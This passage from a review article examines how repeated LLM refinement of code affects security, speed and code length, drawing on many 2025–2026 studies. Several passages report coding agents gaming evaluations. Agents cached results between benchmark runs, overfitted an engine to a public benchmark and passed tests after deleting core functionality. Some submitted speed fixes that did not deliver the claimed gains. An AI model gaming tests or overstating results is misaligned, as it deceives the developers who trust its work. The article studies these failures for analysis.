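| Open-ended | 67 | 14 | Input validation (29.8%) |
| Security | 38 | 7 | Cryptography (21.1%) |

Feature prompts led to the most vulnerabilities (158), but they also required new behaviour, so the programs had to grow. The study had no human programmers adding the same features, so it can't show whether GPT-4o did worse than a person would. The ten programs also gained 67 vulnerabilities under open-ended prompts, a result that is easier to interpret because those prompts specified no particular change.

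Efficiency prompts led to the most critical vulnerabilities. Many were memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer. Programs often prevent these errors with checks that take a little time to run. In one example, GPT-4o removed such a check from a memory-allocation function in the first round. When given security prompts, it sometimes replaced standard cryptographic functions with its own, used outdated methods, or added layers of encryption and validation that did not fit together.

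One of the paper's case studies follows a database program through ten open-ended rounds. The original used parameterised queries, which send a user's input to the database separately from the command, so that the input can't run as part of the command. The program then changed as follows:

- By round 2, GPT-4o had simplified the queries and removed the parameters.
- By round 4, it was building queries by joining pieces of text, the classic opening for SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an input field.
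- By round 6, it had added a cache that did not check its input properly.
- By round 8, it had added support for transactions, along with race conditions, errors that depend on the timing of simultaneous requests.
- By round 10, it had built a general layer for database access with several injection flaws.

The simplification in round 2 may have been the most damaging change, because it removed the program's main defence before most of the growth.

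### What the counts mean

Versions averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds 3 to 7 and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10. These averages seem inconsistent with the reported total of 387 distinct vulnerabilities. Each round produced 40 versions, so if "first rounds" means rounds 1 and 2, the averages imply 168 + 940 + 744 = 1,852 vulnerabilities.

The two figures agree if the researchers counted each flaw only once, even when it survived across several versions. Each flaw would then have lasted a little under five rounds on average. Each of the 40 loops would have gained about 9.7 flaws, with roughly six still present near the end. That is plausible, and it would mean that later rounds removed some flaws while adding others.

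The paper's best-known figure, a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, is harder to interpret. It appears only in the abstract, and the results don't give critical vulnerabilities by round. The original programs had no critical vulnerabilities, so the figure can't be an increase over them. If it is an increase over the first round, critical vulnerabilities grew much more slowly than vulnerabilities of all kinds, whose average number more than doubled between the first and middle rounds.

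The initial code was clean, so the count of flaws could only stay at zero or rise in the first round, and any false alarm would look like degradation. A stronger design would also include programs with known flaws for the model to repair. The researchers recorded a net improvement in 27% of the rounds with security prompts, mostly among the first three, but losses in later rounds outweighed these gains.

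Shukla and colleagues recommend at most three rounds in a row without human review. They did not test that limit, and it may be too high for code that starts secure, given the average of 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first rounds. The evidence better supports their other recommendation, a review after every round.

### Complexity as a possible cause

Vulnerabilities rose with complexity (correlation 0.64). For every 10% increase in complexity, the number of vulnerabilities rose by 14.3% on average (95% confidence interval 10.7% to 17.9%). If greater complexity causes vulnerabilities, limiting growth would also limit vulnerabilities.

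Complexity and the number of vulnerabilities both rise with the number of rounds, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other. The paper partly answers this objection with a regression that includes the round number and the type of prompt, in which complexity still predicts the number of vulnerabilities.

The regression coefficient for complexity is 0.64, the same as the simple correlation. If complexity and vulnerabilities both increase from round to round, accounting for the round number should normally lower the coefficient. The two could match if the other influences happened to cancel out, but the paper doesn't explain the match. The regression also treats all 400 versions as independent, although successive versions of a program share much of their code, so the true margin of error is probably wider than the reported one.

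The regression also does not account for length, which often rises with complexity and gives flaws more places to occur. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) describes earlier research by El Emam and colleagues, in which most of a standard set of design metrics no longer predicted faults once the analysis accounted for size. Length may not explain the whole increase in vulnerabilities, since vulnerabilities per unit of complexity rose by about 4% for each 10% increase in complexity. But we can't tell how much length does explain without the line counts.

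A feature request can also cause both code growth and vulnerabilities. Adding a second way to log in, for example, creates new branches and opportunities for mistakes, and shortening the code would not necessarily remove those mistakes. Researchers could test the effect of length directly by giving a model the same feature request with and without a length limit, then comparing the vulnerabilities in programs that pass the same tests.

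### A larger experiment with four models

In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) used 24 Python and Java programs, which averaged 124 lines and had between 5 and 20 tests each. Each model took every program through ten rounds with each of four types of prompt, producing 96 chains, one for each combination of program and prompt type.

In 43.7% of the GPT-4o chains, the analyser Semgrep found more vulnerabilities at the end than at the start. The rate was 52.8% for feature prompts, 44.5% for open-ended ones, 38.2% for performance and 28.6% for security. These four rates are only approximate, because they average 41.0% instead of 43.7%, and 28.6% of 24 chains is not a whole number. But feature prompts had the worst results and security prompts the best, as in the experiment by Shukla and colleagues.

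The other 56% of GPT-4o's chains ended with the same number of vulnerabilities or fewer. The overall rate also counts a chain that gains one minor warning the same as one that gains five critical flaws.

For three other models, Chen and colleagues counted only critical and high-severity vulnerabilities. That count rose in 10.5% of chains for GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3. These rates aren't comparable with GPT-4o's 43.7%, which covers every level of severity. The average count per program rose by 0.13 with GPT-5-Nano, but fell by 0.01 with Sonnet and by 0.13 with DeepSeek.

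Within each type of prompt, the number of changed lines correlated only weakly with degradation, with coefficients between 0.07 and 0.16. This is consistent with the 0.64 correlation for complexity, since a model can rewrite a whole program without making it more complex. These results suggest that the content of an edit matters more than its size.

### Deleted checks that an analyser misses

An analyser looks for dangerous patterns in the code it receives, so it may not notice that an earlier version contained a useful check. Consider an invented function that returns a report from one folder, `REPORTS`:

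```python
def read_report(name):
    path = (REPORTS / name).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(REPORTS):
        raise PermissionError(name)
    return path.read_text()
```

A model asked to simplify this function might return:

```python
def read_report(name):
    return (REPORTS / name).read_text()
```

The function shrinks from five lines to two, and its cyclomatic complexity falls from 2 to 1. Every test that requests a real report still passes. But a request for `../passwords.txt` can now return a file from outside the folder. An analyser would warn about this only if it had a rule for such paths and could trace `name` to user input.

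Chen and colleagues give three real examples of changes that Semgrep missed. When asked to simplify code, the model deleted a function called `validate_user_input`. When asked to improve performance, it replaced specific error handling with an empty block that silently discarded errors. When asked for an administrator shortcut, it added a route that bypassed the permission checks.

The first program still used parameterised queries, so losing the validation function removed a second layer of protection without necessarily allowing an SQL injection. The shortcut is more serious. The old permission check is still in the program, but one route no longer reaches it, which shows that new code can bypass a check without deleting it.

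To measure this hidden degradation, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 review each program before and after the ten rounds. They counted a chain as degraded if Claude found more security problems, such as missing checks or weak error handling, in the final program than in the original. Model reviewers often raise false alarms, as Jin and Chen found in tests on correct code. Comparing the before and after reviews reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

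### Why the analyser gate did not help

The researchers compared several safeguards on GPT-5-Nano. The table shows the share of chains with hidden degradation and the total lines added and deleted.

| Safeguard | Hidden degradation | Lines added and deleted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 71,998 |
| Reject new analyser findings | 20.8% | 71,348 |
| Require all tests to pass | 22.9% | 40,977 |
| Both of these checks | 12.5% | 39,590 |
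| Full SCAFFOLD-CEGIS method | 2.1% | 58,216 |

With the analyser gate, no chain ended with more serious Semgrep findings, but hidden degradation rose from 12.5% to 20.8%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may treat a clean scan as proof of safety and attempt larger rewrites. The line counts don't support this, because the model changed almost exactly as much code with the gate as without it. With the test gate, it changed 43% less code, but hidden degradation was slightly higher than with the analyser gate.

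Selection could explain part of the rise. Suppose 10% of proposed revisions introduce a pattern that the analyser flags, and another 2% delete a check without triggering a warning. If the gate rejects the first group and the model tries again until a revision passes, about 2.2% of accepted revisions will have a deleted check, compared with 2% of proposed ones. This increase is too small to account for the reported rise on its own.

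The difference could also be due to chance. The two rates correspond to 12 and 20 chains out of 96, and a gap that large would appear more than one time in ten even if the gate had no effect. The combined gate, which includes the analyser, also brought the rate back to 12.5%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that code can pass a scan after losing defences, but only weak evidence that scanning makes these losses more frequent.

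### Four checks on every revision

The full method reduced hidden degradation to 2.1%, or two chains out of 96. This drop is much harder to attribute to chance, which would produce so large a difference from the unprotected loop only about one time in a hundred. The method accepts a revision only if it passes four checks:

1. The program must pass all its tests.
2. The number of critical and high-severity analyser findings must not rise, and the risk score per 1,000 lines must stay within a set tolerance.
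3. The change in the program's length must stay within a fixed limit for that round.
4. The security features that the system has marked for protection must still be present.

For the fourth check, a separate agent lists protected features before each revision. The list includes functions with names such as `validate_` or `sanitize_`, code between a user's input and a sensitive operation such as opening a file, and patterns such as parameterised queries and permission errors. In the `read_report` example, the line that raises `PermissionError` would be on the list, so the system could reject the two-line version even though it passed its tests and scan.

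If a revision fails, the model receives an explanation and can try again. After too many failures, the system keeps the previous version. It also stores lessons from rejected revisions, such as a rule against deleting validation functions, and includes them in later prompts.

The length limit restricts how fast a program can change, but not how large it can become. With a limit of 30 extra lines per round, a program could still gain 300 lines in ten rounds. The paper defines the limit in two ways. One caps added and deleted lines separately, while the other caps only the net change, so a model could replace the entire program with new code of the same length.

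One weakness of the risk score per 1,000 lines is that adding harmless lines lowers it. A 100-line program with a risk score of 2 has a density of 20. Adding 100 harmless lines lowers the density to 10, which leaves room for a new lower-severity flaw. The separate cap on critical and high-severity findings prevents added lines from making room for serious flaws that Semgrep can detect.

It isn't clear which checks caused the improvement, because Chen and colleagues did not report hidden degradation for the partial versions of the method they tested. The combined test and analyser gate had a rate of 12.5%, so the improvement probably came from the protected features, the length limit, the stored lessons or some combination. The protected features are the most likely explanation because they address the kind of loss the reviewer was asked to find.

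However, the method rejected 39% of proposed revisions and completed 77% of the refinement tasks, while the unprotected loop completed them all. Matching names and patterns can also miss changes. If a model kept the name and parameters of a validation function but emptied its body, a check of the function's signature alone would not detect the change.

### Evidence from newer models

The ten-round experiments don't cover the strongest models of late 2026, but *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) gives a reason not to assume that newer models have solved the problem. On one task, earlier models used a plain text search, while the newest ones treated the user's search text as a regular expression (a pattern for matching text). This made the search more flexible, but it also let an attacker supply a pattern that takes an enormous amount of time to process, a vulnerability the plain text search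 did not have.

The type of request also mattered in a test of multi-turn coding. In *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*, Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025) gave 32 models tasks either in a single request or over three turns, and used the same final tests for both. With Claude Opus 4, the share of programs that were both correct and secure was 51.9% for single requests. It fell to 30.8% when each turn added functionality, but only to 47.7% when later turns asked for refactoring.

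Most of that loss came from programs that no longer worked. The share of all programs that worked but were insecure rose only from 12.7% to 14.7%. But among working programs, the insecure share rose from about 20% to 32% when features were added one at a time, and stayed at about 19% with refactoring. GPT-5 showed a similar rise with added features, from about 17% to 25%. The researchers joined the output of all three turns before testing the feature tasks, which may have broken some working programs.

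Kadam's four-call comparison of Self-Refine and the analyser loop also measured security. The table's first measure is the share of programs with at least one security finding, and the second is the share that worked and passed security tests on the CWEval benchmark.

| Measure | Model | Single answer | Self-Refine | Analyser loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security findings (%) | Opus 5.5 | 42.7 | 38.1 | 13.8 |
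| | gpt-oss-120b | 44.9 | 41.4 | 16.1 |
| | Gemma 4 31B | 44.8 | 40.7 | 15.4 |
| | Gemma 4 26B | 48.7 | 40.2 | 16.5 |
| Working and secure (%) | Opus 5.5 | 74.9 | 71.7 | 79.9 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 45.0 | 47.2 | 53.1 |
| | Gemma 4 31B | 49.5 | 48.0 | 56.3 |
| | Gemma 4 26B | 47.3 | 46.9 | 52.7 |

One round of self-criticism made no clear difference to security in tests. The analyser loop removed about two-thirds of the flagged programs, but its gains on CWEval were only 5 to 8 points, each within the margin of error. On BaxBench, which attacks running applications, both Gemma models improved by more than the margin of error. The loop therefore seems to fix some real vulnerabilities, though far fewer than the drop in warnings suggests. These results cover only a few rounds, so they don't rule out the gradual losses seen in the ten-round experiments.

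Refinement looks better when the original code has flaws to fix. Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, gave four Claude models one round to repair their programs after a separate model had reviewed them. The average number of analyser findings fell by 9% for Opus 4.8 and by 54% for Sonnet 5. When the feedback also included the analysers' warnings, the reductions rose to between 29% and 69%. However, 15% to 22% of repairs introduced a type of finding absent from the original program. The study did not test whether the repaired programs still worked, so a model could have lowered the count by deleting useful code.

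*On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) also found that targeted refinement consistently improved insecure code, by 12% to 49% in Java depending on the prompting method. These findings are compatible with those of Shukla and colleagues, because a repair round can improve a program with many known flaws more than one that experts have already checked.

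Sometimes a program needs to grow to become secure, because a missing protection such as account lockout can't be added without extra code. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, asked five coding assistants to build a small website with a login page. With the basic prompt, none of the sites locked an account after repeated failed attempts, which left them open to password guessing. The researchers then asked the assistants to compare their code with a list of NIST guidelines and add whatever was missing. After one round, all five sites locked accounts. The researchers counted security features more than they looked for new flaws, so the study may overstate the overall benefit.

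## Effects on running speed

Speed can be a good reason for a program to grow, but longer code is not reliably faster. Tables of stored results and logging both add lines, but a table can save a great deal of repeated work, while logging slows the program slightly. Some large gains need no extra code. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons Learned*, give the example of a program that multiplies two matrices with three nested loops. Swapping the two inner loops leaves its length unchanged but makes it faster, because it then reads memory in a better order.

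### Four requests to "write better code"

In January 2025, a data scientist repeatedly asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to "write better code", with no other feedback, and measured how the program's speed changed. Each request included the whole conversation so far. The task was to write a Python program that takes a million random whole numbers between 1 and 100,000, finds the smallest and largest whose digits add up to 30, and returns the difference. The first program converted each number to text to add up its digits, and took 657 milliseconds on a laptop.

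| Version | Main change | Time (ms) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | | 657 | 1.0 |
| Round 1 | Integer arithmetic, digit sums computed in advance | about 243 | 2.7 |
| Round 2 | NumPy arrays, several processes at once | about 129 | 5.1 |
| Round 3 | More classes, digit sums from text again | about 160 | 4.1 |
| Round 4 | Numba compiler, asynchronous tasks | about 6 | about 100 |

NumPy is a library that processes whole arrays in compiled code, and Numba translates Python functions into machine code. The program from round 2 crashed until the data scientist corrected it by hand. Round 3 made the code longer and slower, but round 4 made it about 27 times as fast. A rule that ended the loop at the first slower version would have missed most of the gain.

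The fourth version also had features that nobody had requested and that didn't help find the two numbers, though a large business might want them in a live service. It recorded measurements for the monitoring system Prometheus, shut down cleanly if the operating system stopped it, and printed its timings in a formatted table.

### The same task with detailed instructions

The data scientist then started again and asked for an efficient algorithm, parallel processing where appropriate, and no code beyond what the problem needed. The instructions also required Claude to plan its optimisations before writing. Claude's first answer was a short program that ran in 11.2 milliseconds, 59 times as fast as the original. In each of the first three follow-ups, the data scientist told Claude that the code was still not fully optimised and that Claude had been fined $100.

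The first revision was much slower, at only 9.1 times the original speed. It split the work between several processes, each of which probably had to compile the code again. It also introduced a serious bug by replacing the decimal digit sum with faster bit operations that add a number's digits in base 16. The number 30 is 1E in base 16, so the program gave it a digit sum of 15 instead of 3.

The next two revisions reached 65 and 100 times the original speed, but only after manual fixes to their use of Numba. Both still had the wrong digit sum, so their times are for a different problem. In the fourth round, the data scientist asked for a fix to that bug, and the corrected program ran 95 times as fast as the original, in about 7 milliseconds.

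The two series ended at nearly the same speed, but the second produced far less code, which is good evidence that the monitoring and formatting features added little or nothing to the first series' speed. The detailed instructions also produced most of the speedup before any refinement, since the four later rounds only cut the time from 11.2 to about 7 milliseconds.

In both series, Claude missed a large speedup by never removing duplicates, even though a million draws from 100,000 possible values produce each value ten times on average. The first answer could also have skipped most of its digit sums with one extra condition, because a number matters only if it is below the smallest match so far or above the largest. The lowest possible match is 3,999 and the highest is 99,930. Once the program has found both, only about 4% of the numbers fall outside that range and still need a digit sum.

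These results come from one task, one run of each series and a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times. The timings may not cover exactly the same work, because the original function generated the random numbers itself, and the one in the second series received them as input. The task also suits this kind of optimisation unusually well, because plain Python is slow at arithmetic and compiling the code makes it much faster. Compiling would do little for a program that spends most of its time waiting for a database.

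### Speed and length measured together

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to report both running time and code length after every round. *SysLLMatic* (Peng, Gupte and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. Its system finds the slow parts of a program with a profiler, which records where the program spends its time. The model then chooses from a catalogue of 43 optimisation patterns, rewrites the code and receives feedback from tests and timings.

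The researchers applied the system with GPT-4.1 to five Java applications of 8,000 to 400,000 lines and measured their speed and size after one round of feedback. The table gives the change in average file length and average cyclomatic complexity per function for the files the system optimised.

| Application | Speed-up | File length | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioJava | 3.62 | +10.5% | +2.1% |
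| Fop | below 1.1 | −7.7% | +1.7% |
| PMD | below 1.1 | −3.6% | −1.0% |
| GraphChi | below 1.1 | +15.3% | +21.1% |
| ZXing | below 1.1 | +15.0% | +3.4% |

The average speed-up was 1.54, but almost all of it came from BioJava. The other four applications each gained little speed and must have averaged only about 1.02. The code for GraphChi and ZXing grew the most, while the code for Fop and PMD got shorter.

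Peng and colleagues also varied the number of feedback rounds from one to four on a set of small scientific programs. Speed improved until the third round and then levelled off. They don't give the length at each round, but the system deleted slightly more lines from these programs than it added (8.6 against 6.8 on average). The programs ran 1.55 times as fast after one round, so optimisation doesn't have to make code longer.

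*ALE-Bench* (2025) tracked code size as o4-mini-high repeatedly refined a C++ program for a contest problem over four hours. The file grew progressively, but the other measure was the contest score rather than running time.

In real projects, later rounds can make code much faster when the feedback is specific. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PerfAgent*, gave GPT-5.1 up to five attempts at each of 102 optimisation tasks in Python repositories. After each attempt, the agent received test results, the measured speed-up and a new profile of the slow parts. The average speed-up rose from 2.5 times after the first attempt to 6.4 times after the fifth.

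In one task, on a text-replacement function in NumPy, the five versions were 1.40, 2.36, 5.56, 5.87 and 5.85 times as fast as the original. The largest jump came when the agent wrote a dedicated function in C, after profiling showed that the remaining time was spent below the Python code. This required new code, but the speedup justified it. The last version was slightly slower than the fourth, but the system keeps the fastest correct version instead of the latest.

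The average speed-up can also fall without any program slowing down. In *KernelBenchX* (2026), which tests models on small programs for graphics processors, refinement raised the share of correct programs from 18.2% to 30.7%, while the average speed-up fell from 1.58 to 1.44. It fell mainly because programs repaired along the way were slower than those that had worked from the start. Programs newly repaired in the first round had an average speed-up of 1.16. Most edits repaired programs or made no substantial change, and few tried to improve speed.

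It is less clear whether a loop beats several independent attempts. Deng and colleagues compared their loop with the best of five runs of another agent, OpenHands, chosen with the help of the hidden tests. Their loop matched human experts on 39.2% of tasks, against 26.5% for the best of five, at about a quarter of the cost. But OpenHands also had different tools, so feedback may not explain the whole gap. *Effect of Abstractions and Prompting Strategies on LLM-Guided High-Performance Optimizations* (2026) found that the best of five single requests came within the same order of magnitude as an earlier 30-round loop on several numerical programs, but this may be because its models were stronger.

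In everyday development, agents' speed fixes add somewhat more code than people's. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) compared pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from both groups. The median request changed 130.5 lines for agents and 81 for people, and the files grew by 1.70% and 0.87% respectively. The change in complexity did not differ between the groups. Growth in both groups was much smaller than the 14-fold growth under the speed prompt in the experiment by Javaji and colleagues, where most of the programs also stopped passing their tests.

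### Separating a better algorithm from added machinery

A better algorithm changes how running time grows with the size of the input. A linear search checks items one by one, so it takes twice as long on twice as much data, even if each step is made ten times faster. A binary search halves a sorted list at each step, so it needs about 10 steps for 1,000 items and about 20 for a million. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Performance Optimization?* (2025), OpenAI's o1 replaced a linear search with a binary search in one program and sped it up by a factor of 9.8.

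Timing a program on two input sizes is often enough to reveal a fixed set-up time. Suppose an old program takes 10 milliseconds for 10,000 items and 100 milliseconds for 100,000, while a new one takes 52 and 70 milliseconds. The new program takes only 18 milliseconds longer for the extra 90,000 items, or 0.2 microseconds per item, compared with 1 microsecond for the old one. But its set-up takes 50 milliseconds, so it is slower for any input below 62,500 items, which a benchmark that used only the larger input would miss.

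Counting the machine instructions a program executes is another useful check, because the count usually varies less than a timing does. Kadam found that in about half of the cases tested, techniques for improving efficiency cut running time without cutting the instruction count. Such a gain can still be real, as with the reordered matrix loops, which do essentially the same arithmetic but spend less time waiting for memory.

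Parallel processing can increase the total work. BioJava finished 3.62 times as fast but used more than twice as many processor cycles, which is a disadvantage on a server whose cores are already busy. The number of cores also limits how much of a speed-up parallel processing can explain. *Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (2025) reports a 339-fold speed-up for one calculation on 48 threads. If the threads account for a factor of at most 48, the other changes to the loops must have contributed a factor of at least seven.

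Compilation and other set-up work save time overall only if the program runs often enough. If set-up takes S seconds and shortens each run from t₁ to t₂ seconds, the change saves time after S/(t₁ − t₂) runs. With one second of set-up, a program whose running time drops from 657 to 6 milliseconds saves time overall by its second run, while one that drops from 11.2 to 7 milliseconds needs about 240 runs.

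A developer's post, *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, describes a text-search tool in which compiling each search pattern in the background takes processing power away from short searches but can speed up long ones. On representative queries where compilation made sense, the gain was about 7%, although a few simple queries ran two to four times as fast. An agent had spent a month improving the underlying search engine against a public benchmark and had fitted the engine closely to it. The engine's performance on other searches became reasonable only after the developer told the agent that a separate, hidden benchmark existed.

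The optimisation itself also uses energy. In *Green Code or Costly Code?*, Emami, Weigell and colleagues (2026) ran a profiler-guided refinement loop on 1,000 programming problems with 11 open models, each in four configurations. In 42 of the 44 combinations, the final programs used more energy than human solutions, by 4% to 886%. Programs from the other two would have to run about 3.4 million and 64 million times to save as much energy as the optimisation used. The human solutions were top-rated submissions, so it would be easier to use less energy than the average developer's code.

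Many benchmarks run the same input repeatedly, so a program that caches its answer can look much faster without speeding up the first calculation. *SWE-fficiency* (2025) found that models tended to add caches and shortcuts for special cases, while experts restructured the code to reduce the work per item. When Deng and colleagues gave an agent only timings as feedback on 100 tasks, their checks flagged 18 of its fast solutions as cheating, and 14 of those kept results or other data between runs. Timing only the first run reduced the number flagged to 3.

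A program can also become faster by doing less than it should. Peng and colleagues found one that passed its tests even though the model had removed its core function, and in the experiment by Shukla and colleagues GPT-4o deleted a memory check to improve efficiency. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, re-ran 30 speed fixes that coding agents had written and project maintainers had accepted. Only 18 produced the claimed gain, three produced a smaller one, and nine had no significant effect or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests didn't cover.

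Once a faster version passes these checks, a developer can remove its additions one at a time, measure it again after each removal, and leave out any that affect neither speed nor required behaviour. The developer can also try tuning the numerical settings of an earlier, simpler version. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) found that on mathematical problems, tuning a single intermediate program often matched or beat the run's best score. About 30% of the lines added during these runs were identical to lines the agents had deleted earlier.

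## Whether asking for simpler code stops the growth

A developer can remove useless additions by hand, but it would be easier if the model left them out or removed them itself. An instruction to keep code simple could shorten the first answer, slow the growth, or reverse it. A program that starts at 100 lines and gains 10 per round reaches 150 after five rounds. If the instruction cuts the first answer to 60 lines, the program still gains 10 lines per round and reaches 110. If it instead cuts the additions to 4 lines per round, the program reaches 120. Growth reverses only if the program becomes shorter than it was in an earlier round, for example by falling from 150 lines to 120.

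Researchers and developers have tried giving the model a standing instruction that applies from the first answer, asking for readability in every round, giving feedback about complexity scores, and running a separate clean-up pass once the code exists. Another approach is to train the model to write concisely.

### A standing instruction from the start

Orlanski and colleagues tried two alternatives to their plain prompt on three GPT models, repeating the instructions at every checkpoint. The anti-slop prompt bans very large functions and classes. It also lists habits to minimise, including unusual defensive checks, variables used only once, comments a person wouldn't write, heavy nesting, long `if`/`else` ladders and many helper methods. The plan-first prompt has the same list of habits and also requires the agent to plan before coding, write the simple solution first, cover edge cases and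 then refactor.

The table gives averages over whole runs. "Solved" is the share of checkpoints where the program passed every test, and "core" is the share where it passed the core tests.

| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Solved | Core | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Plain | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% | 60.7% | $0.66 |
| | Anti-slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% | 57.1% | $0.73 |
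| | Plan-first | 0.55 | 0.40 | 8.2% | 62.2% | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plain | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% | 62.8% | $0.72 |
| | Anti-slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% | 61.2% | $0.90 |
| | Plan-first | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9.7% | 63.3% | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Plain | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% | 66.8% | $1.51 |
| | Anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% | 63.3% | $1.68 |
| | Plan-first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% | 67.3% | $1.61 |

The anti-slop prompt lowered erosion by 34% to 58% and verbosity by 28% to 36%. With it, GPT-5.5's erosion fell well below the human average of 0.34. Some of this improvement may be limited to these measures, because the prompt names several things they count, such as single-use variables and functions with many branches. An agent can also lower erosion by splitting functions, although the prompt also discourages having many helper functions.

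Both prompts improved the code from the first checkpoint, but it still got worse afterwards, by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. The better start is still useful, because at the average rate under the plain prompt, erosion would take roughly 8 to 11 checkpoints to rise by as much as the anti-slop prompt lowered it, and no problem in the benchmark has more than eight.

The one exception was GPT-5.4, whose code under the anti-slop prompt was cleaner at the end of the runs than at the start. One such result among six combinations of model and prompt could be chance. The programs may also still have grown, because both measures are shares, not totals. If a program grows from 200 lines to 600 while its wasteful lines increase from 60 to 150, its verbosity falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

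The prompts that improved quality may also have reduced correctness. Of the 196 checkpoints, GPT-5.5 solved 29 with the plain prompt, 18 with anti-slop and 16 with plan-first. The losses were smaller for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3 Codex solved 22 with both the plain and anti-slop prompts, but only 16 with plan-first. A fourth model, MiniMax M2.7, solved five with anti-slop and four without it. With so few checkpoints solved, chance could explain much of the variation.

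Plan-first slightly raised the core pass rate on all three GPT models, so its losses must have come from the other tests, which cover error handling, less obvious cases and features from earlier checkpoints. Both prompts discourage extra defensive checks, and a model that applies this advice too broadly could leave out a check that those tests require. The prompts also raised the cost per checkpoint by an average of 12%.

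### Keeping a short program short

In *Show and Tell*, Bohr (2025) measured code length directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a Python command-line tool that reads CSV files, checks for required columns and calculates statistics. In a second turn, Bohr gave the model its own program and asked it to improve readability, maintainability and error handling. Bohr ran 40 sessions with each of four system prompts: an empty prompt, instructions to write the minimum code that works, two short example functions, and both the instructions and the examples.

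| System prompt | Tokens in first answer | Tokens added in second turn | Final tokens | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 2,560 | 266 | 2,826 | 1.10 |
| Examples | 2,036 | 268 | 2,304 | 1.13 |
| Instructions | 1,113 | 175 | 1,288 | 1.16 |
| Both | 759 | 126 | 885 | 1.17 |

The instructions cut the length of the first answer by more than half, and adding the examples cut it by 70%. By contrast, Kadam's single-call prompts that named a desired quality made programs longer, so asking for good code evidently doesn't have the same effect as asking for less code.

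Bohr concludes that instructions also reduce later growth, because programs written under them gained fewer tokens in the second turn. But relative to their length, those programs grew slightly more than the others. The number of tokens added is the fairer measure if good error handling for this tool takes about the same amount of code in any version. If the model instead adds code in proportion to what is already there, the instructions made the initial programs shorter but didn't slow their growth. A single revision can't show which explanation is right.

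In a long loop, the shortest programs would catch up with those from the empty prompt after about 22 more rounds if each program kept its growth factor from the second turn, but never if each kept gaining the same number of tokens per round. Either way, the compact start would help in a loop of only a few rounds.

The examples may have had an unusual advantage in this experiment. One of the two functions reads a CSV file, and the other calculates the total number of events, the number of unique users and the average value for each event type. The task required the same statistics, so the examples supplied part of a compact solution as well as a style. Examples from an unrelated program would better test whether style alone carries over.

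The shorter code also had less documentation. Nearly every function and class had a description with the empty prompt, but only 38% did with the instructions, and 28% when the examples were added. Some of the reduction in tokens therefore came from leaving out explanations that a maintainer might have wanted.

Of the 320 programs, 317 passed the only test, which used one valid five-row file and passed any program that wrote a non-empty JSON file or printed summary statistics. A program that had lost its check for missing columns would still have passed, so the experiment can't show whether the instructions made the programs less correct.

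### Readability requests in every round

The strongest evidence against runaway growth comes from Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026), in *From Restructuring to Stabilization*. They had GPT-5.1 refactor 230 Java files for readability, five times each. The files came from a public collection of textbook algorithms, were 50 to 200 lines long and already followed good practice. They also made two damaged variants of each file, one with meaningless names and comments and one with no comments. The model saw only the latest version in each round, so the loop was memoryless.

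A general prompt asked only for better readability, while two others also emphasised either naming or comments. The table shows the share of lines left unchanged in each round under the general prompt.

| Round | Original files | Meaningless names | No comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 31% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 65% | 71% |
| 3 | 86% | 80% | 82% |
| 4 | 89% | 87% | 87% |
| 5 | 92% | 90% | 89% |

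The model did most of the restructuring in the first two rounds, and the three variants of each file became more alike in structure. In the fifth round, it still changed about 8% of the lines in files that had been tidy from the start.

The code also settled at a larger size. The average file grew about 1.3 times, from about 56 lines of code to 73 (one passage of the paper gives 58 as the starting figure). The number of methods nearly doubled, from 3.1 to about 6. Each new method needs at least a signature and a closing brace, and usually a line that calls it, so splitting code into more methods could alone account for about half of the 17 extra lines.

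Comments took up about 28% of the lines in the original files, and their number fell slowly over the rounds. Comments on the same line as code fell from 1.3 per file to 0.2. When a study counts every line, the removal of comments can hide growth in the code. In one file, the first round cut the total from 95 lines to 82 by removing comments and blank lines, while the code grew from 41 lines to 42. After the second round, the file had 47 lines of code and four methods instead of two, but its total of 90 lines was still below the original.

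A growth factor of 1.3 is much smaller than the tenfold growth of Claude's programs under the readability prompt in Javaji's experiment. The very short first answers in that experiment could explain much of the gap. The Java files were also complete programs, so the model didn't need to supply missing data or demonstrations.

The comparison is also evidence against the idea that lost context alone causes runaway growth. Peitek's loop was memoryless too, and in one variant even the names and comments no longer explained what the program was for. That variant grew about as much as the others. A complete program may give the model enough information about its purpose even without the task.

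Jiang's agents, which remembered the conversation, edited far more than the memoryless loop in Peitek's study. Over Peitek's five rounds, the changes added up to about 1.1 times the length of the original program. On small Java programs, Jiang's agents made changes totaling 8 to 31 times the program's length before they first paused, over at most ten requests. The studies count changes differently, but the gap is large. One possible reason is that when an agent can see earlier requests, another request to refactor implies that the previous attempt was not good enough. Without that history, every request looks like the first.

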